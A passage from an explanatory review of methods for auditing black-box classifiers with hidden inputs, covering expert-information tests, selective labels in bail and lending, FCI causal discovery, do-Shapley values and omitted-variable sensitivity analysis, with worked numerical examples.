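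The explainer has to consider more ordinary causes before concluding that the operator uses a secret feature. The operator may have updated the program between the two cases. The program may use an exact date of birth where the data include only age in years. Someone may have matched a score to the wrong person, as occasionally happened in ProPublica's data. A few mismatched pairs in a large dataset may therefore be only weak evidence of a secret feature.

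Finding no mismatched pairs proves even less. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion possible combinations, so two people may never match on all of them. Comparing nearly identical people instead gives weaker evidence, because a small difference in the seen features can change the classifier's decision. In the earlier German credit example, asking for 837 instead of 836 changes the decision even though no feature is hidden. The check also fails to detect a hidden feature that is always the same for people with the same seen features.

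Even a clear positive result doesn't show what the hidden input is, or that it is a confounder. For example, classifiers A and B, introduced earlier, both give different outputs to people with the same x, but only one uses x. Some causal-discovery methods test directly for hidden common causes, but they rely on patterns among several variables and on stronger assumptions.

### Do experts know something the data do not contain?

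When the decision maker is human, different decisions on identical cases are weaker evidence of missing information. A doctor may treat two patients with the same chart differently because one of them looked pale, or because the doctor was tired that evening. Neither reason is in the chart, but only the pallor is information about the patient.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test for whether experts use such information. The null hypothesis is that once one knows the recorded features X, the expert's prediction Ŷ carries no further information about the outcome Y, which they write as

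Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

If the doctor admitted one of two patients with the same X to hospital and sent the other home, the null hypothesis implies that she was as likely to pick the wrong patient as the right one. Swapping her two decisions should then leave the number of mistakes unchanged on average. If she had useful information that nobody recorded, swapping the decisions should tend to increase the number of mistakes.

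The test pairs up the most similar cases, swaps the expert's two predictions within each pair with probability one half, and counts the errors in the resulting dataset. It repeats the swapping and counting many times. The p-value is approximately the share of swapped datasets in which the expert makes fewer errors than in the real one, with ties broken at random. The test does not need a model of how the expert decides.

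Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The recorded features were the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure based on blood tests, pulse, blood pressure and a few other facts. The researchers treated the doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

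The doctors did not do well if judged only by accuracy. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the adverse outcomes, compared with 99% for the doctors. A cut-off of 7 would have been right 79% of the time but missed more than a quarter of the adverse outcomes.

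The test still found that the doctors had information beyond the nine features. Swapping matters only in pairs where both the decisions and the outcomes differ, and in nearly all of these pairs the doctor had admitted the right patient.

| Pairs compared | Doctor admitted the right patient | Doctor admitted the wrong patient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
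| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

One can check the top row by hand. Six pairs matter, so the coin flips have 64 possible outcomes. The swapped dataset has fewer errors than the real one in one outcome and the same number in six. Counting each tie as half gives 4/64, or 0.0625, close to the 0.061 that Alur and colleagues obtained with 1,000 random datasets.

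In every row but the last, the paired patients matched exactly on all nine features. The last row uses all 1,808 pairs, including 265 that did not quite match. The proof that false alarms are rare then requires the extra assumption that doctors treat patients with nearly the same features in nearly the same way. With many features, few cases would be close enough to pair, and Alur and colleagues say their method does not scale well to such data.

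A low p-value shows that the extra information exists, but doesn't measure its importance. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were relevant to the question. The test also doesn't identify the information. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include them, and a patient's medical record may not either, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

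The main difficulty with the medical result is that admitting a patient can itself affect the outcome. An admitted patient can have an urgent procedure for bleeding that might have stopped at home, and the data would then count the admission as correct. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and that they could see whether patients who were sent home came back. These two facts reduce the problem but do not remove it, and the paper lists decisions that influence outcomes as an important limitation of its approach.

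The expert in this procedure does not have to be human. An auditor could pair defendants with identical recorded features and check whether those with the higher COMPAS score reoffended more often. This could detect the same kind of hidden feature as the test by Tan and colleagues, but exact matching would avoid false alarms from badly fitting curves. ProPublica's regression gave later offences a positive weight, which was rougher evidence of the same kind.

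Like *Distill-and-Compare*, the test also misses hidden inputs that do not predict the outcome. For example, a judge may be harsher to badly dressed defendants, but if clothing does not predict what defendants do, swapping her decisions changes nothing on average. An explainer would need to know about that input just as much as about a predictive one.

### When outcomes exist only for some people

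Both tests need outcomes, but the decision often determines whether there is an outcome to record. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases him, and a lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017, using the machine-learning term "label" for a recorded outcome. Medicine has an older name, verification bias, for a closely related problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients.

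The swapping test cannot be used on ordinary bail data, because in every pair that matters, one defendant was released and the other jailed, and nobody knows what the jailed defendant would have done if released.

Hidden information makes the missing outcomes more misleading. Suppose 100 defendants have the same record. Fifty seem calm in court, and 10% of them would fail to return if released. The other fifty seem agitated, and 40% of them would fail to return, so the true rate for this record is 25%. A judge releases 45 of the calm defendants and 5 of the agitated ones. On average, 6.5 of these 50 fail to return, a rate of 13%. A model trained on released defendants would learn 13% and apply it to everyone with that record. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* points out that many existing methods avoid this error only by assuming that nothing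 unrecorded influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome.

Selection can also distort explanations of the classifier's scores. Suppose x and z are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, the score is x + 2z, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 1. Among all applicants, the average score is 1 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, so the explainer gets the correct weight of 1 for x even though she can't see z. If she has data only on approved loans, everyone with x = 0 must have z = 1 and a score of 2. Approved applicants with x = 1 score 1 or 3, which also averages 2, so x appears to have no effect. Lending Club releases data on the loans it finances, so an explainer who uses such data should consider that selection may have distorted her results.

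### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a method called contraction for comparing a model with human judges despite the missing outcomes. Contraction starts with the most lenient judge, because her cases have the fewest missing outcomes, and uses the model to make her decisions stricter.

Suppose the most lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants. To see how the model would do at a release rate of 80%, we remove the 100 released defendants with the highest predicted risk. Court records show what the remaining 800 did. If 60 of them failed to return, the failure rate is 6%, because we divide by all 1,000 defendants and count those in jail as not having failed. We can then compare this rate with that of a stricter judge who released 80% of her defendants. If 75 of her 1,000 defendants failed to return, the model would have achieved the same release rate with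 fewer failures.

Contraction only ever jails more people, so it never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- The judges must hear similar cases, as they would if the court assigned cases at random.
- They must differ in leniency. The method cannot assess a release rate higher than that of the most lenient judge, and that judge must have heard enough cases.
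- The outcome must be of the yes-or-no kind.
- The model must agree with the lenient judge about the defendants she jailed, or at least the disagreement must not matter much.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. The lenient judge jailed 100 people, perhaps for reasons nobody recorded, and the method keeps them in jail whatever the model predicts. If the model alone would have released 40 of them, it would have had to jail 140 of the people she released to reach the same release rate. Suppose 55 of the remaining 760 failed to return. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 might also have failed to return, so the model's true failure rate could be anywhere from 5.5% to 9.5%.

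Pooling the decisions of many judges does not remove the problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections require everyone to have some chance of being in the labelled data. If all judges agree that a certain kind of defendant must stay in jail, the data will never contain outcomes for such defendants.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the same reasoning to 758,027 bail decisions in New York City. Among judges in the same courthouse, month and day of the week, release rates varied from judge to judge, but the recorded characteristics of their defendants did not. When the judges were sorted into five groups by leniency, the most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges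 had ranked defendants as the model did, all their additional detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. These additional detentions lowered failures to appear by 9.9%, whereas jailing the same number of people in order of the risk the model predicted would have lowered them by 20.1%.

Kleinberg and colleagues needed a further assumption about what the judges saw. Among released defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient judges and those released by strict judges must be equally risky on average. If lenient judges were especially good at spotting trustworthy people, the defendants they released would be safer than their records suggest, and the model's results would look too good.

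Contraction evaluates a model's predictions rather than explaining a judge's decisions. It uses the decisions only to find out whose outcomes are available, so the same decisions would give the same result whatever the judge had based them on.

### Later work on selective labels

A newer approach gets better evidence by running a trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024; journal version 2025) randomizes whether the human sees an AI system's recommendation in each case. A human makes every decision, so the trial is possible even where the law forbids automatic decisions.

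D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains why this allows an exact comparison between humans with and without the recommendation. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the recommendation, judges release 800, of whom 720 return to court. With it, they release 820, of whom 742 return. Because the trial assigned cases at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would return if released. The judges with the recommendation released 22 more of these people, so they must have jailed about 22 fewer people needlessly, even though we don't know how many either group jailed needlessly in total. This assumes that a defendant's behaviour depends on whether the judge released him, not on how the judge decided, and that the decision about one defendant does not affect another's behaviour.

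The same data give only a range for an AI system that would decide alone. D'Amour recalls from his work on small loans that he could check the AI's predictions when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers approved. When it would have lent and the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. The officers may have acted on information they never recorded, so an auditor can't safely use the records of similar borrowers to fill in the missing outcomes.

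Data from two groups of decision makers can still narrow the range. Suppose an AI would approve 700 of 1,000 applicants. Careful loan officers would approve 500 of these 700, of whom 470 would repay and 30 default. More generous officers would approve 560, of whom 460 would repay and 100 default. The generous officers' results alone leave 140 outcomes unknown. But the careful officers' results show that at least 470 of the 700 would repay, and the generous officers' results show that at least 100 would default, so only 130 outcomes remain unknown. D'Amour notes that the resulting range is narrower than one based only on the most lenient decision maker, as in contraction.

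*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) keeps the same division between exact answers and ranges. It derives ranges for some measures of error when a judge has seen more than the records contain. It gets a single answer only by assuming that the recorded features account for which outcomes are missing and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) also allows for people changing in response to a published model. If a lender announces a new scoring rule, different people may apply or the same people may change their habits, and the lender then sees outcomes only for those the new rule accepts.

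### Information or noise?

Kleinberg and colleagues also ran an analysis that comes closer to explaining the judges. They trained a model, in effect a surrogate for the judges, to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, using only the recorded features. They then simulated releasing defendants in the order of the surrogate's predictions and compared the results with those of the judges' real decisions.

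The surrogate did much better than the judges, even though it lacked the unrecorded facts available to them. If those facts had helped the judges, the surrogate should have done worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever moved judges away from their usual practice, perhaps their mood or a defendant's appearance, was mostly noise that the judges treated as information.

The doctors' results are a reason to read this conclusion narrowly. The doctors were also less accurate than a simple rule, yet they could tell apart patients who looked identical in the data. Alur and colleagues describe how an expert may notice something important that is missing from an algorithm's data, but combine it with the recorded facts so crudely or inconsistently that the algorithm still makes better predictions overall. Poor accuracy therefore shows only that any benefit from the judges' private information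 is smaller than the harm done by their other errors.

A surrogate trained on case files predicts what judges usually do with a given file. When a judge decides differently, the difference alone doesn't show whether she used useful information missing from the file or was influenced by noise. She may have noticed something the file doesn't record, her habits may differ from those of other judges, or the surrogate may have failed to learn a pattern in the file. Because the file doesn't record her impressions, the explainer would have to get them from her or from someone who was in the courtroom.

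## Can causal methods separate features that matter from features that only correlate?

An explainer who knows that information is missing still has to work out which of the features she can see affect the output. If she can query the classifier, she can change a feature and see whether the output changes. If she has only audit data, she has only correlations, and researchers have tried to draw causal conclusions from these in two ways. In causal discovery, they look for patterns of correlation that only certain causal arrangements could produce. In sensitivity analysis, they assume a hidden feature of a given strength and calculate how far it could shift an estimate.

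### A causal graph with room for hidden causes

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, apply causal discovery to classifiers. They start with a table of named features for each case, such as the shape of a bird's wing in a photograph, together with the classifier's output. They use this table to learn a graph of which variables cause which. Because they need only the outputs, an auditor could also use the method on a proprietary classifier that she cannot query.

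They use an existing algorithm called FCI (fast causal inference), which allows any two variables to share a cause that nobody recorded. They tell the algorithm only one fact in advance, which is that the output does not cause the features. The graph can then show four things about a feature:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → output | The feature is a cause of the output |
| feature ↔ output | The feature is not a cause, but a hidden variable influences both |
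| feature ∘→ output | The feature is a cause, or shares a hidden cause with the output, or both |
| no edge | The feature and the output are independent, at least among cases that agree on certain other features |

A feature with no edge to the output may still affect it through another feature in the graph.

FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables. For each pair, it tests whether the two variables are associated, first in the whole dataset and then among cases that share the same values of other variables. It deletes the edge as soon as one test finds no association.

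FCI then works out the directions of some edges by looking for common effects. A car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. Flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated in general, but among cars that fail to start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. Holding a common effect fixed creates an association between its causes. In a chain of causes, by contrast, holding the middle variable fixed removes the association between the two ends. FCI looks for variables A, B and C with edges A–B and B–C but no edge A–C. If it deleted the edge A–C without holding B fixed, it puts an arrowhead at B on both remaining edges, which means that B causes neither A nor C.

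### The missing circle

Sani and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 artificial black-and-white images, each containing some combination of a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, a circle and a rectangle. Only vertical bars and circles affected the label. According to the equations printed in the paper, the label is 1 for 38% of images with neither, 78% with only a circle, 88% with only a vertical bar and 98% with both. A neural network they trained on the pixels predicted the label correctly for 81% of 2,000 new images. The best possible rule is to predict 1 whenever there is a vertical bar or a circle. That rule would be right 81.4% of the time, so the network had probably learned something close to it.

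The shapes also depend on each other. For each image, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, which sets the chance of a horizontal bar, and one minus that number sets the chance of a vertical bar. An image with one kind of bar therefore tends to lack the other. Horizontal bars and circles each make a rectangle more likely. If the network follows the best rule, it gives a positive output this often:

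| Shape | Images with it | Images without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 100% | 50% |
| Horizontal bar | 67% | 83% |
| Rectangle | 76% | 73% |

They then removed the circle from the list of features, to simulate a feature nobody had labeled, and ran FCI on the two bars, the rectangle and the output. The algorithm marked the rectangle with a two-headed arrow, meaning it shares a hidden cause with the output but does not affect it. This is correct, and the hidden cause is the circle.

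The equations show how FCI can reach this answer. The horizontal bar is associated with the output only because it tends to replace the vertical bar. Among images with a vertical bar, or among images without one, it makes no difference to the output. FCI therefore deletes the edge between the horizontal bar and the output after holding the vertical bar fixed. The rectangle keeps its edge to the horizontal bar, which makes rectangles more likely, and its edge to the output, because circles make both the rectangle and the output more likely. This is the pattern A–B–C with the rectangle in the middle. Since FCI did not need to hold the rectangle fixed to delete the edge, both remaining edges get an arrowhead at the rectangle, so the rectangle cannot be a cause of the output. The output cannot be a cause of the rectangle either, so the edge between them also gets an arrowhead at the output.

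The paper describes the horizontal bar as independent of the label when nothing is held fixed. That does not fit its equations, in which the two bars share a cause. The result for the rectangle still holds, because it requires only that FCI deleted the edge without holding the rectangle fixed.

### Why some edges stay undecided

Sani and colleagues call the vertical bar a possible cause of the output. The bar does cause the output, but the relations among these four variables would look the same if the two also shared a hidden cause, so FCI can't give a more definite edge than ∘→.

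When only one feature is seen, FCI can never determine whether the classifier uses it. Classifiers A and B, introduced earlier, produce identical data although only B uses x, so FCI would draw x ∘→ output for both.

To draw a definite arrow, FCI needs other variables that affect the feature. Suppose schooling and local wages both raise income and are unrelated to each other. If something hidden, such as family wealth, raised both income and the lender's score, then among people with equal incomes, those with less schooling would tend to have more wealth and therefore higher scores. If schooling and local wages don't help predict the score once income is known, the explainer can rule out such a hidden cause and draw income → score. She can't do this if the lender also uses schooling, or if schooling is associated with the record the lender bought, because schooling would then still help predict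 the score.

An explainer may therefore run the algorithm correctly and find only undecided edges. Sani and colleagues say this means the features and assumptions are not rich enough to identify the causes, not that the analysis has failed. Extra knowledge can help, such as knowing that certain features cannot cause one another.

### Influences that cancel out

FCI treats independence as evidence that there is no causal link. This assumes faithfulness, which rules out influences that cancel exactly. The XOR classifier violates faithfulness because its output always depends on x but is uncorrelated with it. FCI would delete the edge between x and the output, and the explainer would conclude that x does not matter.

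The rectangle in the simulation comes close to violating faithfulness. Images with rectangles have more circles, which raises the rate of positive outputs, but they also have more horizontal bars and so fewer vertical ones, which lowers it. These influences nearly cancel, so the rate is 76% with a rectangle and 73% without. Among images without a vertical bar, the gap is wider, at 54% against 42%, but FCI never makes that comparison if it has already deleted the edge between the rectangle and the output. With 5,000 images and a 5% threshold, the comparison over all images would miss the difference about four times in ten, and FCI would then delete the edge. The graph would still correctly show that the rectangle does not cause the output, but the explainer would lose the evidence that a cause was missing. Sani and colleagues show one learned graph and do not report how often new samples would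 produce the same one.

### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues also applied the method to two networks trained on real images. For the first, they sorted photographs of birds into nine broad groups and kept 3,538 images. The network classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. Each photograph came with 312 yes-or-no descriptions of the bird, which they merged into 26 attributes. They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each attribute appeared as a cause or possible cause of the output. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape appeared most often.

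The second network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 74.55% accuracy. The data consisted of 120 images that a radiologist had labelled as pneumonia and 119 with no findings. The features were seven findings from the radiologists' written reports. In 100 resamples, the most stable causes or possible causes were atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung).

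For comparison, they ran LIME and SHAP on the same networks. Both highlighted regions of the image, such as the bird's body or large parts of the lungs. A reader cannot tell from a highlighted wing whether the network responds to the wing's shape or its pattern, since both are in the same place. FCI can distinguish them because a person has labelled each one separately.

The results agree with common sense about birds and lungs, but this agreement is weak evidence that they describe the networks. A network can be accurate for reasons that no expert would expect, as with the wolves and the snow. Sani and colleagues call their assessment subjective, say they have no expertise in either field, and acknowledge that nobody knows the true causes of the networks' outputs. The resampling shows how much the graph varies with the sample, but it would not reveal a false assumption, because every resample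 relies on the same assumptions. The count also combines definite arrows with undecided edges, so a feature could have a high count even if its association with the output came entirely from a hidden cause.

Because the comparison X-rays had no findings, every X-ray with one of the seven findings was presumably a pneumonia image. If the network recognised pneumonia patients only by the kind of scanner the hospital had used for them, its output would still be associated with effusion, even though painting out the fluid would not change that output. Scanner settings were not among the features, but Sani and colleagues suggest that annotating them might be informative.

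Missing edges are hard to interpret in such a small sample. If the network called five of six images with a nodule pneumonia, and half of the other images, the p-value would be about 0.1 and FCI would delete the edge. The bird dataset is larger but has more attributes to hold fixed. Four attributes with five values each divide its 3,538 images into 625 groups, with an average of fewer than six images per group. Sani and colleagues therefore held at most four attributes fixed at a time. This avoids some weak tests, but FCI will keep a false edge if removing it requires holding five fixed.

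A better check would be to edit the images and see whether the output changes. Sani and colleagues suggest doing this with realistic artificial images, for example by adding an effusion to a healthy lung. They also describe an informal test of Google's image-labelling service, which labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. When someone crudely recoloured the hand beige, the label changed to "monocular". This test required query access, and an auditor who has it may not need FCI for the features she can edit.

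### Shapley values with hidden causes

FCI shows whether a feature may be a cause, but not how much it contributes. In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) study do-Shapley values, which are Shapley values where v(S) is the average output if someone set the features in S by hand. They prove that these values are the only way of dividing up the output that meets four conditions, one of which is that a feature with no effect gets zero. They also examine when the values can be computed from recorded data without running the classifier.

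Their answer requires a known causal graph that shows which variables influence which others, and which pairs share a hidden cause. The values can be computed if no variable is connected to one it directly influences by a shared hidden cause or a chain of them. For example, a chain connects A and C if A shares a hidden cause with B, and B shares another with C.

Suppose a lender's score uses only income and debt, and both are affected by family wealth, which nobody recorded. If income does not itself affect debt, the condition holds. People with high incomes have an average score of 0.8 if their debts are low and 0.6 if their debts are high. Only a fifth of them have high debts, so their overall average is 0.76. Half of the whole population has high debts, so giving everyone a high income without changing their debts would produce an average of 0.70. The do-Shapley value uses this second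 average. *Causal Shapley Values* likewise concludes that when two features are linked only by a common cause, the causal value equals the one that breaks the correlation between them. If income also affects how much people can borrow, the condition fails, because the data do not show how much of the link between income and debt comes from income and how much from wealth.

The condition also fails for the lender's bought record if the record and income have a common cause. Income then shares a hidden cause with the score, which it directly influences. For a case with x = 1, the do-Shapley value of x is 0 for classifier A, because setting x does nothing, and 0.4 for classifier B, because setting x to 1 raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.9. The data are the same for both classifiers, so no formula that uses only the data can give the right value for each. *Identification of Conditional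 Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) cites an earlier theorem by Tian and Pearl that covers the general case. One can calculate a variable's effect on all the others from the data if and only if no chain of hidden causes connects it to a variable it directly influences.

The result by Jung and colleagues is useful when hidden variables influence the classifier's inputs, but not when a hidden variable is itself an input and correlates with an input the explainer can see. In their simulations, three features with weights of 3, 0.4 and 1 determined an outcome. They measured how closely the estimated feature rankings matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the reverse order. Their most robust estimator scored between 0.8 and 1.0 across three causal graphs, while Shapley values based on conditional averages scored between −0.74 and 0.52. They gave the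 estimator the correct graph each time, but an outsider studying a lender would not have it.

Later work has mostly made the values easier to compute. With d features there are 2^d sets S, about a million for 20 features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that an exact calculation takes exponential time unless the problem has further structure. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) trains one causal model of all the variables and computes every average from it, instead of deriving a separate formula for each set. The model can include hidden confounders, but only for questions that the graph makes answerable in principle.

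Other variants also need a source of causal information. Bucur (2025) describes Causal SHAP, which multiplies Shapley values by estimates of causal strength. A hidden common cause could distort those estimates too. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) divides the confounding in an estimated effect among the recorded variables, so an auditor can see which ones she most needs to adjust for. It assumes that the recorded variables include every confounder.

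*cc-Shapley* points out that causal Shapley values for a model can mislead someone studying the real outcome. In its example, a model uses one feature only to correct another. The correcting feature has a negative causal Shapley value, although it does not lower the outcome. The negative value is reasonable as an explanation of the model, because the model does respond to that feature.

### How large could the bias be?

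When the data cannot identify an effect, an explainer can still ask how wrong her estimate might be. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace this approach to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The explainer assumes a hidden cause of a certain strength and recalculates the effect, then tries stronger hidden causes until the effect disappears. An expert then judges whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

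Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, give a formula for linear regression. For a score f, a seen feature x and a hidden feature z, the size of the omitted-variable bias is

|bias| = √[ R²_f × R²_x / (1 − R²_x) ] × (residual spread of f / spread of x)

R²_x is the share of the variation in x that z explains. The residual is the part of the score left over after the regression on x, and R²_f is the share of the residual's variation that z explains. Spread means standard deviation. If the regression includes other seen features, all these quantities are computed after accounting for those features.

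In the first row of the table in the missing-features section, f = x + 2z, and x and z have a correlation of 0.6. The slope on x alone is 2.2, and the residual, f − 2.2x, has a spread of 1.6. The explainer can compute both numbers without seeing z. The correlation gives R²_x = 0.36, and R²_f is 1 because x and z together determine the score exactly. The bias is therefore 1.6 × √(0.36/0.64) = 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2, which is the difference between 2.2 and the true weight of 1.

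Cinelli and Hazlett had studies of people in mind, where chance and countless small causes affect the outcome, so they treat R²_f = 1 as an extreme scenario. For a scoring program it is the normal case. If a program adds up weighted features and always returns the same score for the same inputs, the hidden features together must explain everything that the seen ones leave over. The explainer then needs only one assumption, about how strongly the hidden part of the score correlates with x. For a slope of 2.2 and a residual spread of 1.6, the possible values are:

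| Assumed correlation between x and the hidden part | Largest bias | Possible true weight of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.04 to 2.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.70 to 2.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.00 to 3.40 |
| 0.81 | 2.20 | 0 to 4.40 |

If she also knows that the hidden part of the score tends to rise with income, the true weight must be in the lower half of the range.

A result from Cinelli and Hazlett explains the last row. In their extreme scenario, a hidden feature can erase the whole slope if it explains at least as much of the variation in x as x explains of the variation in the score. Here x explains 65% of the variation in the scores (the surrogate's R²), and 0.81 squared is also about 0.65. High fidelity therefore offers some protection, but only against hidden features that are weakly related to x.

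The same calculation gives a rough answer about race in COMPAS. When Rudin and colleagues added race to their linear model of the general score, the error fell by an amount that means race explained about 3.8% of the remaining variation. The square root of 0.038 is about 0.19, so if the missing part of the score has a correlation of 0.19 with race among people with the same recorded history, it could account for all of the model's weight on race. A correlation of −0.19 would mean that the true weight was twice as large. The 22 missing questionnaire items on work, schooling and drugs could easily have a correlation of that size in either direction.

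### Which number to report

Cinelli and Hazlett recommend that every regression table include a "robustness value". This is the share of the variation in both x and the residual that a hidden feature would need to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends the calculation to cases where everyone in a group has the same value of x, as neighbours do if x is the average rent in their area.

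The robustness value can make an explanation of a classifier look safer than it is, because it assumes that the hidden feature leaves part of the residual unexplained. For the lender it is 72%, while the extreme scenario gives 65%. The difference is greater when x explains little. In Cinelli and Hazlett's example, a survey in Darfur found that people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes towards peace. The robustness value was 13.9%, but in the extreme scenario a hidden feature would need to explain only 2.2% of the variation in who was injured. The 13.9% figure is reasonable for an outcome as unpredictable as people's attitudes, but 2.2% would be the relevant figure if the outcome were the output of a fixed program.

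The formula also covers several hidden features, because one can add up their contributions to the score and treat the sum as a single feature. The sum may include squares and interactions, as well as nonlinear effects of the seen features that the regression missed.

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2022) derives similar bounds for classifiers that are not linear. These bounds apply to a broad class of averages, such as the average effect of changing a feature. The bias again depends on how much the hidden features add to the prediction of the output and how strongly they are related to the seen feature. If a program returns only yes or no, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs, the hidden features explain everything the seen ones do not. The explainer then has to make an assumption only about how strongly the hidden features are related to the seen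 feature. The bound is still on an average, and the effect for one applicant may be quite different.

*Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a bound of the same form for the correlation that remains between two variables after accounting for others. FCI relies on tests for such correlations, so these bounds might eventually help show which edges a small amount of missing information could change.

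### How strong a link is plausible?

The result depends on the correlation that the explainer assumes, which the data do not provide. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that data alone cannot refute even the assumption that the bias is zero. The data also cannot set an upper limit on the bias. As the assumed correlation approaches 1, the range of possible weights grows without limit.

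Analysts often compare the hidden feature with a seen one. In the Darfur survey, Cinelli and Hazlett argue that sex probably did more to determine who was attacked than any unrecorded characteristic, because the attackers targeted women for sexual violence. They show that a hidden feature as strongly related to injury and attitudes as sex could not eliminate the result. They warn that informal comparisons can mislead, because leaving out the hidden feature distorts the apparent strength of the seen ones. They provide formulas that correct for this. For example, if age explains 10% of the variation in income, a hidden feature that is equally strong and unrelated to age explains 11% of the variation that age leaves. With a residual spread of 1.6, this hidden feature could bias the slope on income by up to 0.6.

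Such comparisons need a reason to think that hidden and seen features are alike. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) reports a warning from the literature that there is no inherent reason to expect the bias from unobserved variables to resemble the bias from observed ones. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of expert knowledge in sensitivity analysis as an open problem. A lender decides what to ask on its form and what to buy elsewhere, so the two kinds of feature may differ systematically. A record bought because the form contains nothing similar could have a low correlation with income, while one bought to check applicants' reported income would have a very high correlation.

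A few queries would remove the need to guess. Suppose the explainer's audit data give a slope of 2.2 and a residual spread of 1.6, and two volunteers submit forms that change only their incomes. If the lender keeps their records fixed, the explainer finds that the true weight is 1. The bias is therefore 1.2, so R²_x / (1 − R²_x) must be (1.2 / 1.6)², or 0.5625. This gives R²_x = 0.36 and a correlation of 0.6. She now knows how strongly the hidden part of the score is related to income, without seeing the record or knowing what it contains. The calculation assumes that the score is a simple sum, and more pairs of queries at other incomes and for other volunteers would help to check this.

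### Sensitivity analysis for fairness

Kilbertus and colleagues apply sensitivity analysis to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to another group, such as another race. In their example, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. The assumed causal graph has race influencing both features, and earlier grades influencing the test score. To make a fair prediction, one estimates and uses only the part of the earlier grades that race doesn't account for, and the part of the test score that neither race nor earlier grades account for.

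This works if the two leftover parts are independent. If something unrecorded, such as the quality of a student's school, raises both, the estimated relationship between grades and test scores will include some of its effect. The leftover parts may then still carry the influence of race. Kilbertus and colleagues let the two parts be correlated up to a chosen limit and find the largest unfairness that could result. An auditor can also start from the greatest unfairness she would accept and calculate what correlation would produce it.

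With more features, the auditor cannot set every correlation to the limit, because some combinations are impossible. If one leftover part has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated. The method therefore searches for the worst combination that is possible. Kilbertus and colleagues report that even with strong confounding, their fair predictors lost less fairness than ordinary predictors, including those that left out the protected attribute. In their analysis, the hidden variable affects the students' features, but the predictor has no hidden inputs.

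*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) uses shares of explained variation, as Cinelli and Hazlett do, to study disparities between groups. In its example, the paper estimates how much a gap in cardiovascular health would shrink if the groups had similar levels of education. Experiences of discrimination could affect both education and health, so the paper also calculates how much of the variation in each they would need to explain for the estimated reduction to disappear. A regulator could apply the same method to a lender by estimating how much a gap in approval rates would shrink if incomes were equal, then checking how strong a hidden record would need to be to change the result.

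## What can be done when features inside images or text have no labels?

An explainer may have every pixel of an image or every word of a text and still lack labels for the features the classifier uses, such as snow in a photograph or a complaint about slow service in a review.

Many explanation methods for images produce a heat map, which colours each pixel by its importance to the output. As with the highlighted wing in the bird photographs, the map does not show which property of a region matters. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. One classifier outputs the average brightness. Another outputs 1 if the two pixels have the same colour and 0 otherwise. For an all-white picture, both classifiers output 1 and each pixel has a Shapley value of 0.25 under both, so the heat maps are identical. But turning both pixels black lowers the brightness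 classifier's output to 0 and leaves the other classifier's output at 1.

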